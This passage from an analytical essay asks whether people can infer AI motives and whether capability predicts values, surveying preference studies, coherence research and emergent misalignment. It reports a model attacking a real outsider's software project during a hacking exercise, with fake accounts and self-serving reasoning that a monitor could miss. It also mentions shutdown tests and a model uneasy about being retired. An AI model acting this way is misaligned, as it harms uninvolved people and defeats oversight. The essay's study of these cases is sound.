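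Post-training also strengthened patterns such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and weakened "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". When a user asked how it felt about possibly being retired by Anthropic, the base model wrote that it had no strong sense of self-preservation and would accept the decision. The finished model wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". So post-training doesn't only remove human-sounding reactions, and here it seems to have added one. The base model may have been repeating stock phrases from earlier chatbots, which now appear in training data.

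These comparisons cover only the amount of post-training that one company gave one model. Reward alone can produce goal-directed behaviour without human examples to copy, since programs have learned to play chess and Go better than any person by playing against themselves. The evidence on language models is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which models struggled to learn new kinds of encryption that were rare in their pretraining text, which suggests that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities. In another study, small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn new abilities from scratch.

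Researchers who compared models' internal patterns before and after post-training have found few new ones, under 1 per cent of the total in one case. But Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may be better at finding patterns that people can recognise. If so, these methods would be most likely to miss the most alien changes.

They say the persona account has not seemed less useful to them since post-training grew so much in 2025, though they have not measured this. Chat assistants are also the easiest case for the account, because almost everything they do in training is something a helpful person might do. An AI that spent most of its training reading industrial sensors, or running hundreds of factories at once, would have far fewer human examples to draw on.

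Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, thinks AI systems could be safe even if training left them with a tangle of strange motives. They would need to refuse opportunities to act against people, and they might do so reliably for reasons that no human would have. He compares them to image-recognition programs, which are dependable enough for many uses even though they can be fooled by changes to a picture that wouldn't fool a person. But he accepts that the less human an AI's motives are, the harder it is to predict what it will do in a new situation, and he thinks relying on such motives in AIs smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

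## How well human intuition reads the motives of an AI

People constantly predict each other's behaviour without knowing anything about neurons. A woman who sees her neighbour run out of his house, look at his watch and wave at a departing bus expects him to chase it or call a taxi. She guesses what he believes and wants, then works out what a sensible person would do next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance, and pointed out that it also works on some machines.

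Dennett compared the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, which for a chess computer would mean tracking every electrical charge. Someone who takes the design stance expects a thing to do what its makers built it to do, as we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it was set for. A person playing against a good chess computer can rarely predict its moves with either of these. But she can assume that it wants to win and knows the position, look for its best move and prepare for that. Dennett thought that if this method reliably predicts what something does, the thing has beliefs and goals in the only sense that matters.

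An observer needs to know a system's goal to use the stance. The rules of chess supply a goal, but no such rules exist for an AI that manages a company's email, so people tend to guess its goal from their own experience. They may also use the stance too readily. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues suggest that our ancestors were safer assuming that a rustle in the leaves was a lion, and that this habit may help explain why people see a mind in a chatbot.

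### Anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism

*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another supplement to the Yudkowsky and Soares book, describes two ways of misunderstanding a machine. Its example of anthropomorphism is the covers of old science-fiction magazines, which showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off beautiful women. The artists presumably imagined themselves in the alien's place and found the woman attractive, without asking whether a giant insect would. People make the same mistake if they predict that AIs will take revenge on humanity for making them work without pay, because a machine can be intelligent without having whatever makes people resentful.

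Mechanomorphism means expecting a system to be blind or literal-minded because it is a machine. An example is the prediction that an AI will carry on with its task like a runaway lawnmower until it has wiped out humanity, never realising that nobody wanted this. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligent AI to be deadly, but for a different reason. They think a system that was good at prediction would know exactly what its operators meant, and they worry that it wouldn't care.

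The world chess champion Garry Kasparov made the mechanomorphic mistake in 1989, when he called it "ridiculous" that a computer might take his title, because he thought a machine would lack intuition and imagination. In 1996, IBM's program Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him in a way that struck him as wonderfully human, and won the game. Deep Blue had found the move by searching through an enormous number of continuations, without any feeling for the position. Kasparov won that match but lost the rematch a year later.

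This story reflects better on human intuition than the supplement suggests. Kasparov misjudged what the machine could do, but he read its priorities well. He wrote that he had won in 1996 largely by never giving it anything concrete to calculate towards. But he had played many computers before, and everyone knew that Deep Blue was trying to win.

The bug-eyed monster is also an imperfect comparison for language models. Unlike an alien insect that has had no contact with people, a language model has learned to play human characters, some of them resentful. If a model starts to complain about its working conditions, a user has some grounds for expecting more complaints. Whether the model would go on to take revenge is a separate question, and the user's feelings about unpaid work do little to answer it.

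### One behaviour, many motives

A chess player who loses every game may want to win and play badly. She may also play superbly and want to lose.

Stuart Armstrong, whose defence of the orthogonality thesis came up earlier, and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that this problem is completely general. They describe an agent's behaviour as the product of a goal and a planner, which is whatever procedure turns the goal into actions, flaws included:

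π = p(R)

Here R is the goal, p is the planner, and π is what the agent would do in every possible situation. An observer who wants to know R can at best see π, but many different pairs of p and R produce the same π. The chess player's defeats are consistent with at least three such pairs.

| Goal | Planner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Always picks the worst move for the goal | Loses |
| To lose | Always picks the best move for the goal | Loses |
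| None | Follows a fixed list of bad moves | Loses |

Watching more games can't show which explanation is true, because π already covers every game she could play. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't help either. Suppose the shortest computer program that reproduces the player's behaviour is a million bits long. A program that describes her goal and her planner can reproduce her behaviour by running the planner on the goal, so it can't be much shorter than a million bits. But an absurd explanation, such as that she is perfectly rational and wants to make exactly the moves she makes, needs only the million-bit program and a few extra lines. The true explanation therefore can't be much simpler than the absurd ones, and it may well be more complicated.

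People infer motives from behaviour by making assumptions that behaviour alone can't justify. They assume, for example, that a chess player who groans when she loses her queen didn't want to lose it. Even a modest assumption can rule out many explanations. For instance, we might assume that a large prize for winning would make the player want to win without changing how she plans her moves. If she had been losing on purpose, she will start to win once we offer the prize, but if she had wanted to win all along, she will go on losing. Such assumptions are fairly safe among people, who groan for similar reasons, but it is less clear which of them are safe for an AI.

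### How far shared context reaches

People can infer each other's motives because they have so much in common. Two people understand a coffee cup in much the same way, so each can make sense of what the other does with one. When a woman's friend sets off for the shops, she knows roughly what might stop him and how he would respond, because the same things might stop her. She understands his goal by finding a similar one in herself, then uses her own skills, concepts and habits to predict what it is likely to lead to.

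Any AI that can do nearly everything people can presents a dilemma. If its abilities come from the same mental processes as ours, we can understand it intuitively. But engineers could also copy it thousands of times and give it more memory and speed, so it might soon be far more capable than any person. If its abilities come from different processes, we may not be able to predict intuitively what its thoughts will lead to, and it will be hard to work out what it is trying to do. Real systems will probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

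We could still get to know an unfamiliar mind by watching it, as a farmer gets to know a bull, but what we learned would hold only while conditions stayed much the same. We can guess how a powerful new job might change a friend by imagining ourselves in her place, but this doesn't work for a mind that works differently from ours. A very capable AI would go through many such changes in its situation as it gained new tools and knowledge.

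This argument is weak where it infers that a system is hard to read because it works differently from a human mind. Deep Blue chose its moves very differently from Kasparov, but he could still tell what it was trying to achieve. Anyone who negotiates, proves a theorem or collects tools for a job faces constraints that don't depend on how they think, and an observer who knows those constraints can follow what they are doing.

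However, Deep Blue only played chess, so it never faced a situation in which its goal might have led to unexpected behavior. Most jobs involve a wider range of situations. A security expert hired to break into one company's network takes it for granted that she mustn't harm a stranger to get in, and her employer assumes this too, so nobody has to tell her. An AI with the same job may know the rule well, but its employer can't be sure that it will give the rule the same weight as she does.

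Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish between intelligence that acts like ours and intelligence that uses the same mechanisms as ours. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", less like ours than an octopus's. A tiny change to a picture can make an image-recognition program mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. A person who made that mistake would have something badly wrong with their sight, but the program may have no general fault. They cite research from 2019 suggesting that such programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see.

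Human abilities also tend to come in a rough order, so that anyone who can do calculus can add. In a strange intelligence, this order can break down, so seeing it do something hard doesn't show that it can do everything people find easier. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write about abilities, but an AI's scruples might be ordered just as oddly. We would be surprised if someone who refused to tell a white lie robbed a bank, but we have much less reason to be surprised by the same combination in an AI.

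Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, goes further and argues that most talk of "super" versions of human traits is nonsense. People see that a program plans more moves ahead than they can and conclude that it has more of whatever they have. He points out that, by that measure, a printed bus timetable is smarter than anyone who can't memorise it. This is a good reason not to infer a whole mind from one measurement. But Rao also thinks special fears of AI make sense only if there is something it is like to be an AI. This seems wrong, because Deep Blue would have beaten Kasparov in 1997 whether or not it had any experiences.

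### Testing people's predictions

Several experiments have measured how well people predict language models, though most concern the models' abilities rather than their motives. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked volunteers how likely a model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed each volunteer how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on 79 kinds of task and trained a small language model to imitate how people revised them. They used this model to compare people's expectations with the actual answers of eight models.

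GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.57 out of 1, for users willing to rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong. It came last for users who wanted to be 99 per cent sure. The gap there was tiny, with all eight models scoring between 0.38 and 0.39, but it shows that a more capable model isn't necessarily more predictable. People who see a model answer hard questions well may trust it on other questions that it gets wrong.

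In one study, volunteers saw that Meta's Llama 2 70B had correctly answered that Hume based morality on sympathy. This made them more confident that it could say which of two narrators had done something clearly wrong, one who stuck a knife in a man's heart or one who took away his son's games for skipping school. The model got that question wrong. The volunteers' mistake was natural, because any person who can discuss Hume can answer it. Much better models now exist, but a correct answer would only show that a model can recognise a wrong act, not that it would avoid one.

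Experience doesn't seem to correct these expectations quickly. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports that ChatGPT's success on a set of maths problems was unrelated to how hard people found them. Volunteers relied on human difficulty anyway, and still did so after seeing many results. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after they had seen evidence against it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls this a fallacy of composition and suggests that anthropomorphism makes it worse.

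*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) tested how well people predict an AI's choices. In the experiment, 300 Americans made nine decisions for real money, such as how much to bet, how much to give to a stranger and whether to cooperate with a partner. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. On every problem, their predictions were on average closer to what people had chosen than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also projected their own tastes onto the AI. Those who had given away more money, for example, tended to expect it to give more. Participants who had used AI more did not predict its choices any better.

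A second group of 300 predicted other people's choices instead of an AI's. They projected their own preferences about as strongly as the first group did, but their predictions were much more accurate. People seem to use the same method to predict both, and it works better on other people because other people are more like them.

The main results concern a single older model, which answered without reasoning first. He and his colleagues accept that newer models may behave more as people expect. But they think people will keep projecting their own tastes onto models, and when two people want different things, their predictions about the same model can't both be right.

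They also show mathematically that these errors can make an improved AI worse for its users. Suppose a woman can make a safe default choice and lose 1 point, or leave the decision to an AI and lose the square of its bias. Working out the best choice herself would take too much effort. She notices only half of the bias, so a bias of 2.2 looks like 1.1 to her. She expects to lose 1.21 points by using the AI and makes the default choice instead. When the AI's makers reduce its bias to 1.8, it looks like 0.9 to her, so she expects to lose 0.81 points and hands over the decision, but she actually loses 3.24.

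### Asking a model and watching what it does

People often learn about each other's values by asking. An incident in July 2026 suggests that asking an AI can go badly wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model tried to get in through a software project run by someone unconnected to the exercise. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. In its reasoning, the model had described its targets as simulated.

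*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to find out whether this was an honest mistake. During a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers paused the simulation just before the model submitted the malicious code and added to this summary as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue or, in separate runs, asked it about what it was doing.

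Once the summary contained about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it continued attacking or preparing to attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers asked about the harm in a separate run, so the model that attacked had not just condemned the attack, and its behaviour was not clearly hypocritical. Asking about harm also directs a model's attention to it. When models attacked, they explicitly considered the harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of runs, depending on the model. In many of the other runs, the danger to a real person may not have affected the model's reasoning.

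All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found in Mythos 5's reasoning supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If he had been, the attack would have been acceptable. When asked whether he was real, the model often argued that he must be an AI because his project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes took dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake, even though the year really was 2026. It also became more likely to call him simulated as it got further into the task. Anthropic found similar "biased reasoning", as well as "recklessness", in its own study of related incidents.

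The model behaved like a builder who is behind schedule and persuades himself that a wall isn't holding up the roof. Human psychology describes this behaviour well, but the cause may be different. The builder may fear losing money or respect. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for completing tasks, even when it did so through false reasoning, though they call their evidence for this indirect.

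Six of the seven models, of which Mythos 5 was the worst case, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. Since nearly all the models condemned the attack, their answers did not help predict which of them would carry it out. If half of all models would attack, and 95 per cent of both attackers and non-attackers condemn the attack when asked, a model that condemns it still has a 50 per cent chance of attacking. The wording of the question also mattered, since the researchers found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models when they asked only whether the maintainer was real.

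Good behaviour can be equally hard to interpret. The researchers ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. But Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be impractical. Someone who believed their reasoning would expect only GPT-5.5 to attack if the practical obstacles disappeared. Opus 5.5 may also have held back because it suspected a test of its behaviour, as recent Claude models often did.

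### Where ordinary reading works

Human intuition is best at following how an AI pursues a task that the observer already knows about. Anyone who has heard of con artists can see why Mythos 5 created fake accounts, even without knowing anything about neural networks. Järviniemi and colleagues read the model's private reasoning, which was in fairly ordinary English, and say they could not have understood the incident without it. A human reader would have misjudged where the model would stop, because most people with the same job would have given up before attacking a stranger.

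Reading a model's reasoning is a less reliable way to judge its motives if the reader accepts the model's explanation of its own behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues say that Anthropic's automated monitor for misbehaviour would probably have missed another incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified. A human reader could make the same mistake, especially one who gives the model the benefit of the doubt as they would a colleague.

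Intuition is also reliable in everyday use, where people can check it constantly. A user who expects a polite, helpful answer from a chat assistant will nearly always get one, so treating the assistant as a helpful person predicts its behavior quickly and accurately. But a thousand ordinary conversations provide very little evidence about what the same model will do when it is stuck on a long task and can finish it only by harming someone.

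## Whether capability predicts values in language models

Language models differ in capability far more than people do, so they offer a better test of whether intelligence correlates with particular values. Researchers often measure a model's capability by its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. They can then check whether higher-scoring models make different choices.

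More capable language models might have more coherent values, meaning that their choices fit together better. They might favour particular things, such as peace over violence, or they might act on their values more. Evidence for one of these possibilities is weak evidence for the others, because a miser and a philanthropist can be equally consistent, and someone can rank charities carefully without ever giving to any.

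### Fitting a scale to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran the best-known test of this kind on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answer "A" or "B". They also swapped the order of the options, because a model may tend to pick whichever comes first. The 500 descriptions make 124,750 possible pairs, so a program selected those that seemed likely to be most informative.

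The researchers then looked for a single scale that would reproduce the choices. Their method treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency in the answers. The probability that the model picks outcome *x* over outcome *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose a cure for a disease has a mean utility of 2, a pet parrot has a mean of 1, and each has a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1/1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should pick the cure over the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. Software adjusts the means and variances until the predicted choices match the real ones as closely as possible. If a model's choices don't follow a consistent order, no set of means and variances will predict them well.

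The fitted scales predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately. These models also had circular preferences less often, such as preferring the cure to the parrot, the parrot to a holiday, and the holiday to the cure. A model choosing at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, since two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent.

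More recent results suggest that this trend levels off. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted scales to the choices of seven newer models on narrower subjects, such as government policies and saving the lives of different animals. The scales correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. The choices of the smallest model, Qwen3.5 9B, fit a single scale almost as well as those of its larger relative Qwen3.6 Plus (93.6 per cent predicted correctly, against 95.6).

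### Improving one option in steps

A scale fitted to a fixed list of outcomes may not predict preferences when one of those outcomes changes. Ajayi and colleagues tested this using the principle that someone who prefers a decent flat to a new car should still prefer the flat if it also has a better view.

They took outcomes from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. They discarded ladders in which the order of the steps was doubtful, which left 100. They compared every step with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, so each model produced 3,000 curves. A curve passes if the win rate never falls as the outcome improves.

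Suppose a ladder describes a holiday that gets better at each step, and the other statement offers a new bicycle. The table shows how often two models might choose the holiday in 20 trials.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing curve | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Failing curve | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 |

The second curve fails because the model chose the holiday 10 times at step 4 but only 9 times at step 5, when the holiday was better.

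On average, the models passed on about 60 per cent of curves. The next table gives the results for models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning (writing out their thinking before answering).

| Model | Curves passed without reasoning | Curves passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
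| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Of the three GPT-5.4 models, the middle-sized one did best both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, passed on 60 per cent of curves without reasoning, slightly more than the full GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. Reasoning helped every model in the table except GLM-4.5 Hybrid.

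The test is very strict, since one small dip fails a whole curve. Most curves did rise overall, and the step number predicted a model's choices much better than chance. But misunderstanding the ladders doesn't fully explain the failures, because when Ajayi and colleagues showed models two steps from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time. Ajayi and colleagues also ran the models at a setting that removes most of the randomness from their answers, so luck probably caused few of the dips.

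A more serious problem is that a model can pass by ignoring the improvements. If it chose the bicycle every time, all seven win rates for the holidays would be zero, and the curve would pass because it never fell. Always choosing the bicycle may be reasonable if it is better than any of the holidays, but it isn't evidence of finely ordered values. Opus 4.6 had the highest score with reasoning, and its average curve was notably flat. Only 58 per cent of its curves had a statistically reliable trend, the smallest share. The share was 86 per cent for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, which passed far fewer curves. Reasoning made reliable trends rarer in all three GPT-5.4 models, so flatter curves may explain part of the increase in their scores.

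The ranking of the models is therefore less trustworthy than the finding that all of them sometimes turned down an option after it had improved. Ajayi and colleagues also point out that developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. They suspect that this training makes the small models more coherent.

Their results conflict less with Mazeika and colleagues' than they first appear to. The earlier study included some very weak models, whose answers were close to random on many questions. Coherence could rise steeply as models learn to understand the questions, then depend mostly on how developers train the models.

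### The same question in different settings

Coherence within one set of questions doesn't guarantee that a model will choose the same way elsewhere. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes with no task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. But the rough order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average match of 0.96 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

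The ranks of individual outcomes changed much more between settings, with about 61 per cent of outcomes ranked significantly differently in at least one pair of settings. In a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other three settings.

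Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting and Llama 3.1 8B the least, the opposite of what we would expect if capability made values more fixed. But a more capable model may be better at working out what readers of a school essay or a Reddit post expect. Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether the settings changed a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wanted. Either effect is a reason not to rely on a ranking obtained without any task when predicting the model's choices.

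### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied coherence in a different sense. They wanted to know whether a model that fails at a task fails in the same way each time, as it might if it were pursuing a wrong goal, or differently each time. They ran each model on the same question at least 30 times and divided its average error into two parts:

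error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a gardener wants an AI to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees, and four models choose these settings on four days:

| Settings | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
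|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23, 23, 23, 23 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 17, 23, 17, 23 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 21, 25, 21, 25 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| 20, 22, 20, 22 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The first two models make equally large errors, but only the first looks as if it is aiming for 23 degrees. The fourth model is better for the gardener than the third because its bias and variance are both smaller. But its error-incoherence is higher, because its bias shrank more than its variance did.

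Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The more a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into shorter and longer halves. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer attempts.

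This is consistent with Ajayi and colleagues' finding that reasoning usually helped, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues compared models with reasoning on and off, while Hägele and colleagues compared attempts in which the same model happened to reason for more or less time. When Hägele and colleagues deliberately allowed models more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for all but one.

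In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. They suggest that such networks learn the right target sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably, and that failures of advanced AI may therefore look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

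Critics objected to this conclusion more than to the measurements. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM imagines a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth. Almost all of its error would count as incoherent, though it would hardly ever be wrong. He also argues that the small networks in the imitation task missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. In another model family, Gemma 3, the larger models' errors were more consistent on four of five groups of questions.

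Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that he would still prefer such a model because its bad behaviour would be less likely to serve a single goal across many copies. That is reasonable if the errors in the tests are typical. But as RobertM points out, a model that was hiding a bad goal could look friendly and only slightly erratic during testing. The paper also excludes an important case, in which developers reward the wrong thing. A capable model will then learn to do that thing consistently, and Hägele and colleagues expect most of its error to come from bias.

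The authors accepted that some of their wording overstated what the results meant for superintelligence and that "coherence" was a confusing name. They revised the text and now use the term "error-incoherence" more often.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions whether the result about reasoning reflects anything about the models. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can make nearly any answer look plausible. Longer attempts would then lead to more varied answers regardless of the model. Hägele and colleagues' comparison of shorter and longer attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

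Inconsistent failures may also have several causes. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that a model may lose track of an important fact during a long task, never look for it, or know it and weigh it badly. The author expects forgetting to be the most common cause and proposes to test this by repeating the fact just before the model decides. If the model's behaviour improves, forgetting was probably the cause. Forgetting wouldn't explain why Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking in the AISI replay after researchers had added repeated reminders that its target was a real person.

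### Whether capable models favour the same things

Two models can have coherent but opposite values, so Mazeika and colleagues also measured how similar the models' values were. They listed each model's 500 utilities in the same order and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of lists. For each pair, they multiplied the matching entries, added up the products and divided the sum by the lengths of both lists (a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The result is 1 if the lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites.

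For example, if one model gives a cure, a parrot and a recession utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and another gives them 1, −1 and 0, the products of the matching utilities add up to 1. Each vector has a length of √2, so the cosine similarity is 1/(√2 × √2) = 1/2.

More capable models had more similar utilities. When each model was compared with the four closest to it in MMLU score, their utilities also differed less at higher capability. This held across models from different families.

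More capable language models have more similar measured values, but there are simpler explanations for this than intelligence leading minds towards the same values. One is that less capable models give noisier answers. Suppose two models have identical values, but half of the variation in their fitted utilities is noise. Their measured similarity would be only about 0.5. If noise made up a tenth of the variation, it would be about 0.9. As the models became more capable, their values would seem to converge even though they had been the same all along.

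Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect that the cause is training data, since developers train large models on much the same text. Developers also use similar post-training methods. Some of the shared preferences are hard to explain as the product of insight. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, reports that the seven models had broadly similar preferences, most of them sensible. They favoured saving more lives over fewer, and elephants over cockroaches. But they also valued the lives of atheists and Muslims much more highly than those of Christians. The models' developers presumably didn't intend this, and one wouldn't expect a mind to discover it by becoming more intelligent.

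Comparisons with people also point to a common source in human writing. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten leading models 3,000 everyday dilemmas in which different choices expressed different values. The models' value profiles correlated with each other at 0.99 to 1.00, and with the profile of a group of 47 people at 0.99. These figures compare averages, which can hide disagreement over particular dilemmas. Still, if the models agree with ordinary people as closely as they agree with each other, their high capability can explain little of that agreement.

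Some values changed with capability in Mazeika and colleagues' data. More capable models were more opposed to an AI gaining power by coercion, but not to it gaining power peacefully. They were also more opposed to having their own values changed in future, although the researchers stress that this isn't evidence that models actively resist such changes. Taken at face value, both trends are evidence against probabilistic orthogonality, the claim that a system's intelligence is of little use in predicting its goals.

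But capability may only indicate how a company trained a model, as planning skill did for the machines built by the clip and staple companies. Companies that can afford to build the most capable models can also afford a lot of safety training, which would discourage coercion. A better test would be to compare equally large models trained on very different writing and check whether their values become more alike as their abilities improve.

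The most widely quoted values in the study are the least reliable. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so small differences in utility produce large differences in the exchange rate between lives. With a slope of 1, a utility difference of 0.7 doubles the exchange rate and a difference of 2.3 multiplies it by ten. When Trhlik and colleagues compared exchange rates across their five settings, the highest rate was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. That variation wouldn't erase a tenfold difference, but it is a good reason not to treat the exact figure as a fixed property of a model.

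### Similar capability, different training

The models mentioned earlier turned hostile after training on insecure code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. That training changed one small habit and left most of their abilities alone, so if capability determined values, their values should have stayed roughly the same.

Capability seems to affect how much narrow training changes a model's general conduct. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 13 models on insecure code and measured how much worse they behaved in general. The correlation between this decline and model size was 0.67, so size accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. The largest model, DeepSeek V3.1, deteriorated most, followed by GPT-4o, while the two smallest hardly changed. One mid-sized model improved.

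Most of this correlation comes from the few models with more than 200 billion parameters. But the paper also cites a comparison within a single model family, using bad medical advice instead of insecure code. About 42 per cent of the answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were misaligned, compared with 0 to 9 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter version.

A possible reason is that larger models are better at picking up what their training examples have in common. In Marks and colleagues' persona account, secretly sabotaged code is evidence of a malicious character, and a more capable model could infer this more readily. Greater capability would then make a model's values more sensitive to its training, but would not by itself make them better or worse.

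*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another explanation, that narrow training erodes the internal structures that earlier safety training built. Both processes could be at work. But erosion can't easily explain why the base version of DeepSeek V3.1 also became clearly worse, because a base model has had little or no safety training to lose.

Comparisons between companies' models also suggest that training matters a great deal, though the models compared are only roughly equal in capability. In the shutdown and hacking tests described earlier, some leading models misbehaved often, while others from the same period almost never did. No one could have predicted which would misbehave just from knowing that they were all highly capable.

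Models can agree on most values and still differ on others. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six models wrote and repeatedly revised their own instructions, with nine runs for each model. Three values appeared in most runs of every model, starting with the first version of the instructions. Two others were common in only some of the models. Because all the models readily expressed the three shared values, those values would not help distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

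### From preferences to behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, and smaller models did so less often. The researchers took this as a sign that capable models increasingly use their values to make decisions. But the models were still only answering a question about preferences, and naming a favourite painting takes no more effort than naming any other.

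In a harder test, Zhou and Ackerman had seven models write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. They told each model that its work was part of a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if it won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges then compared the two pieces of work without knowing which was which.

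If the models had worked harder for what they preferred, the judges should have favoured the first version. They chose it in 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties, and the margin of error includes an even split. None of the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks showed a reliable advantage for the first version. That includes both the small Qwen model and the larger ones, so capability made no visible difference.

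The models could do better work when encouraged. Adding a plea to make a strong effort produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time, and calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so 61.2 per cent of the time. The quality of their work also depended on what the sponsor would fund. When the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, their work was better than work with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time.

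These checks make it unlikely that the judges were too insensitive or that the models ignored the prize. But equal effort does not always show indifference. A conscientious translator works equally well for a charity she loves and one she finds dull, and developers train assistants to do their best for every user. The worse work for harmful causes may also come from training to refuse harmful requests, rather than from a preference that the model weighs against others.

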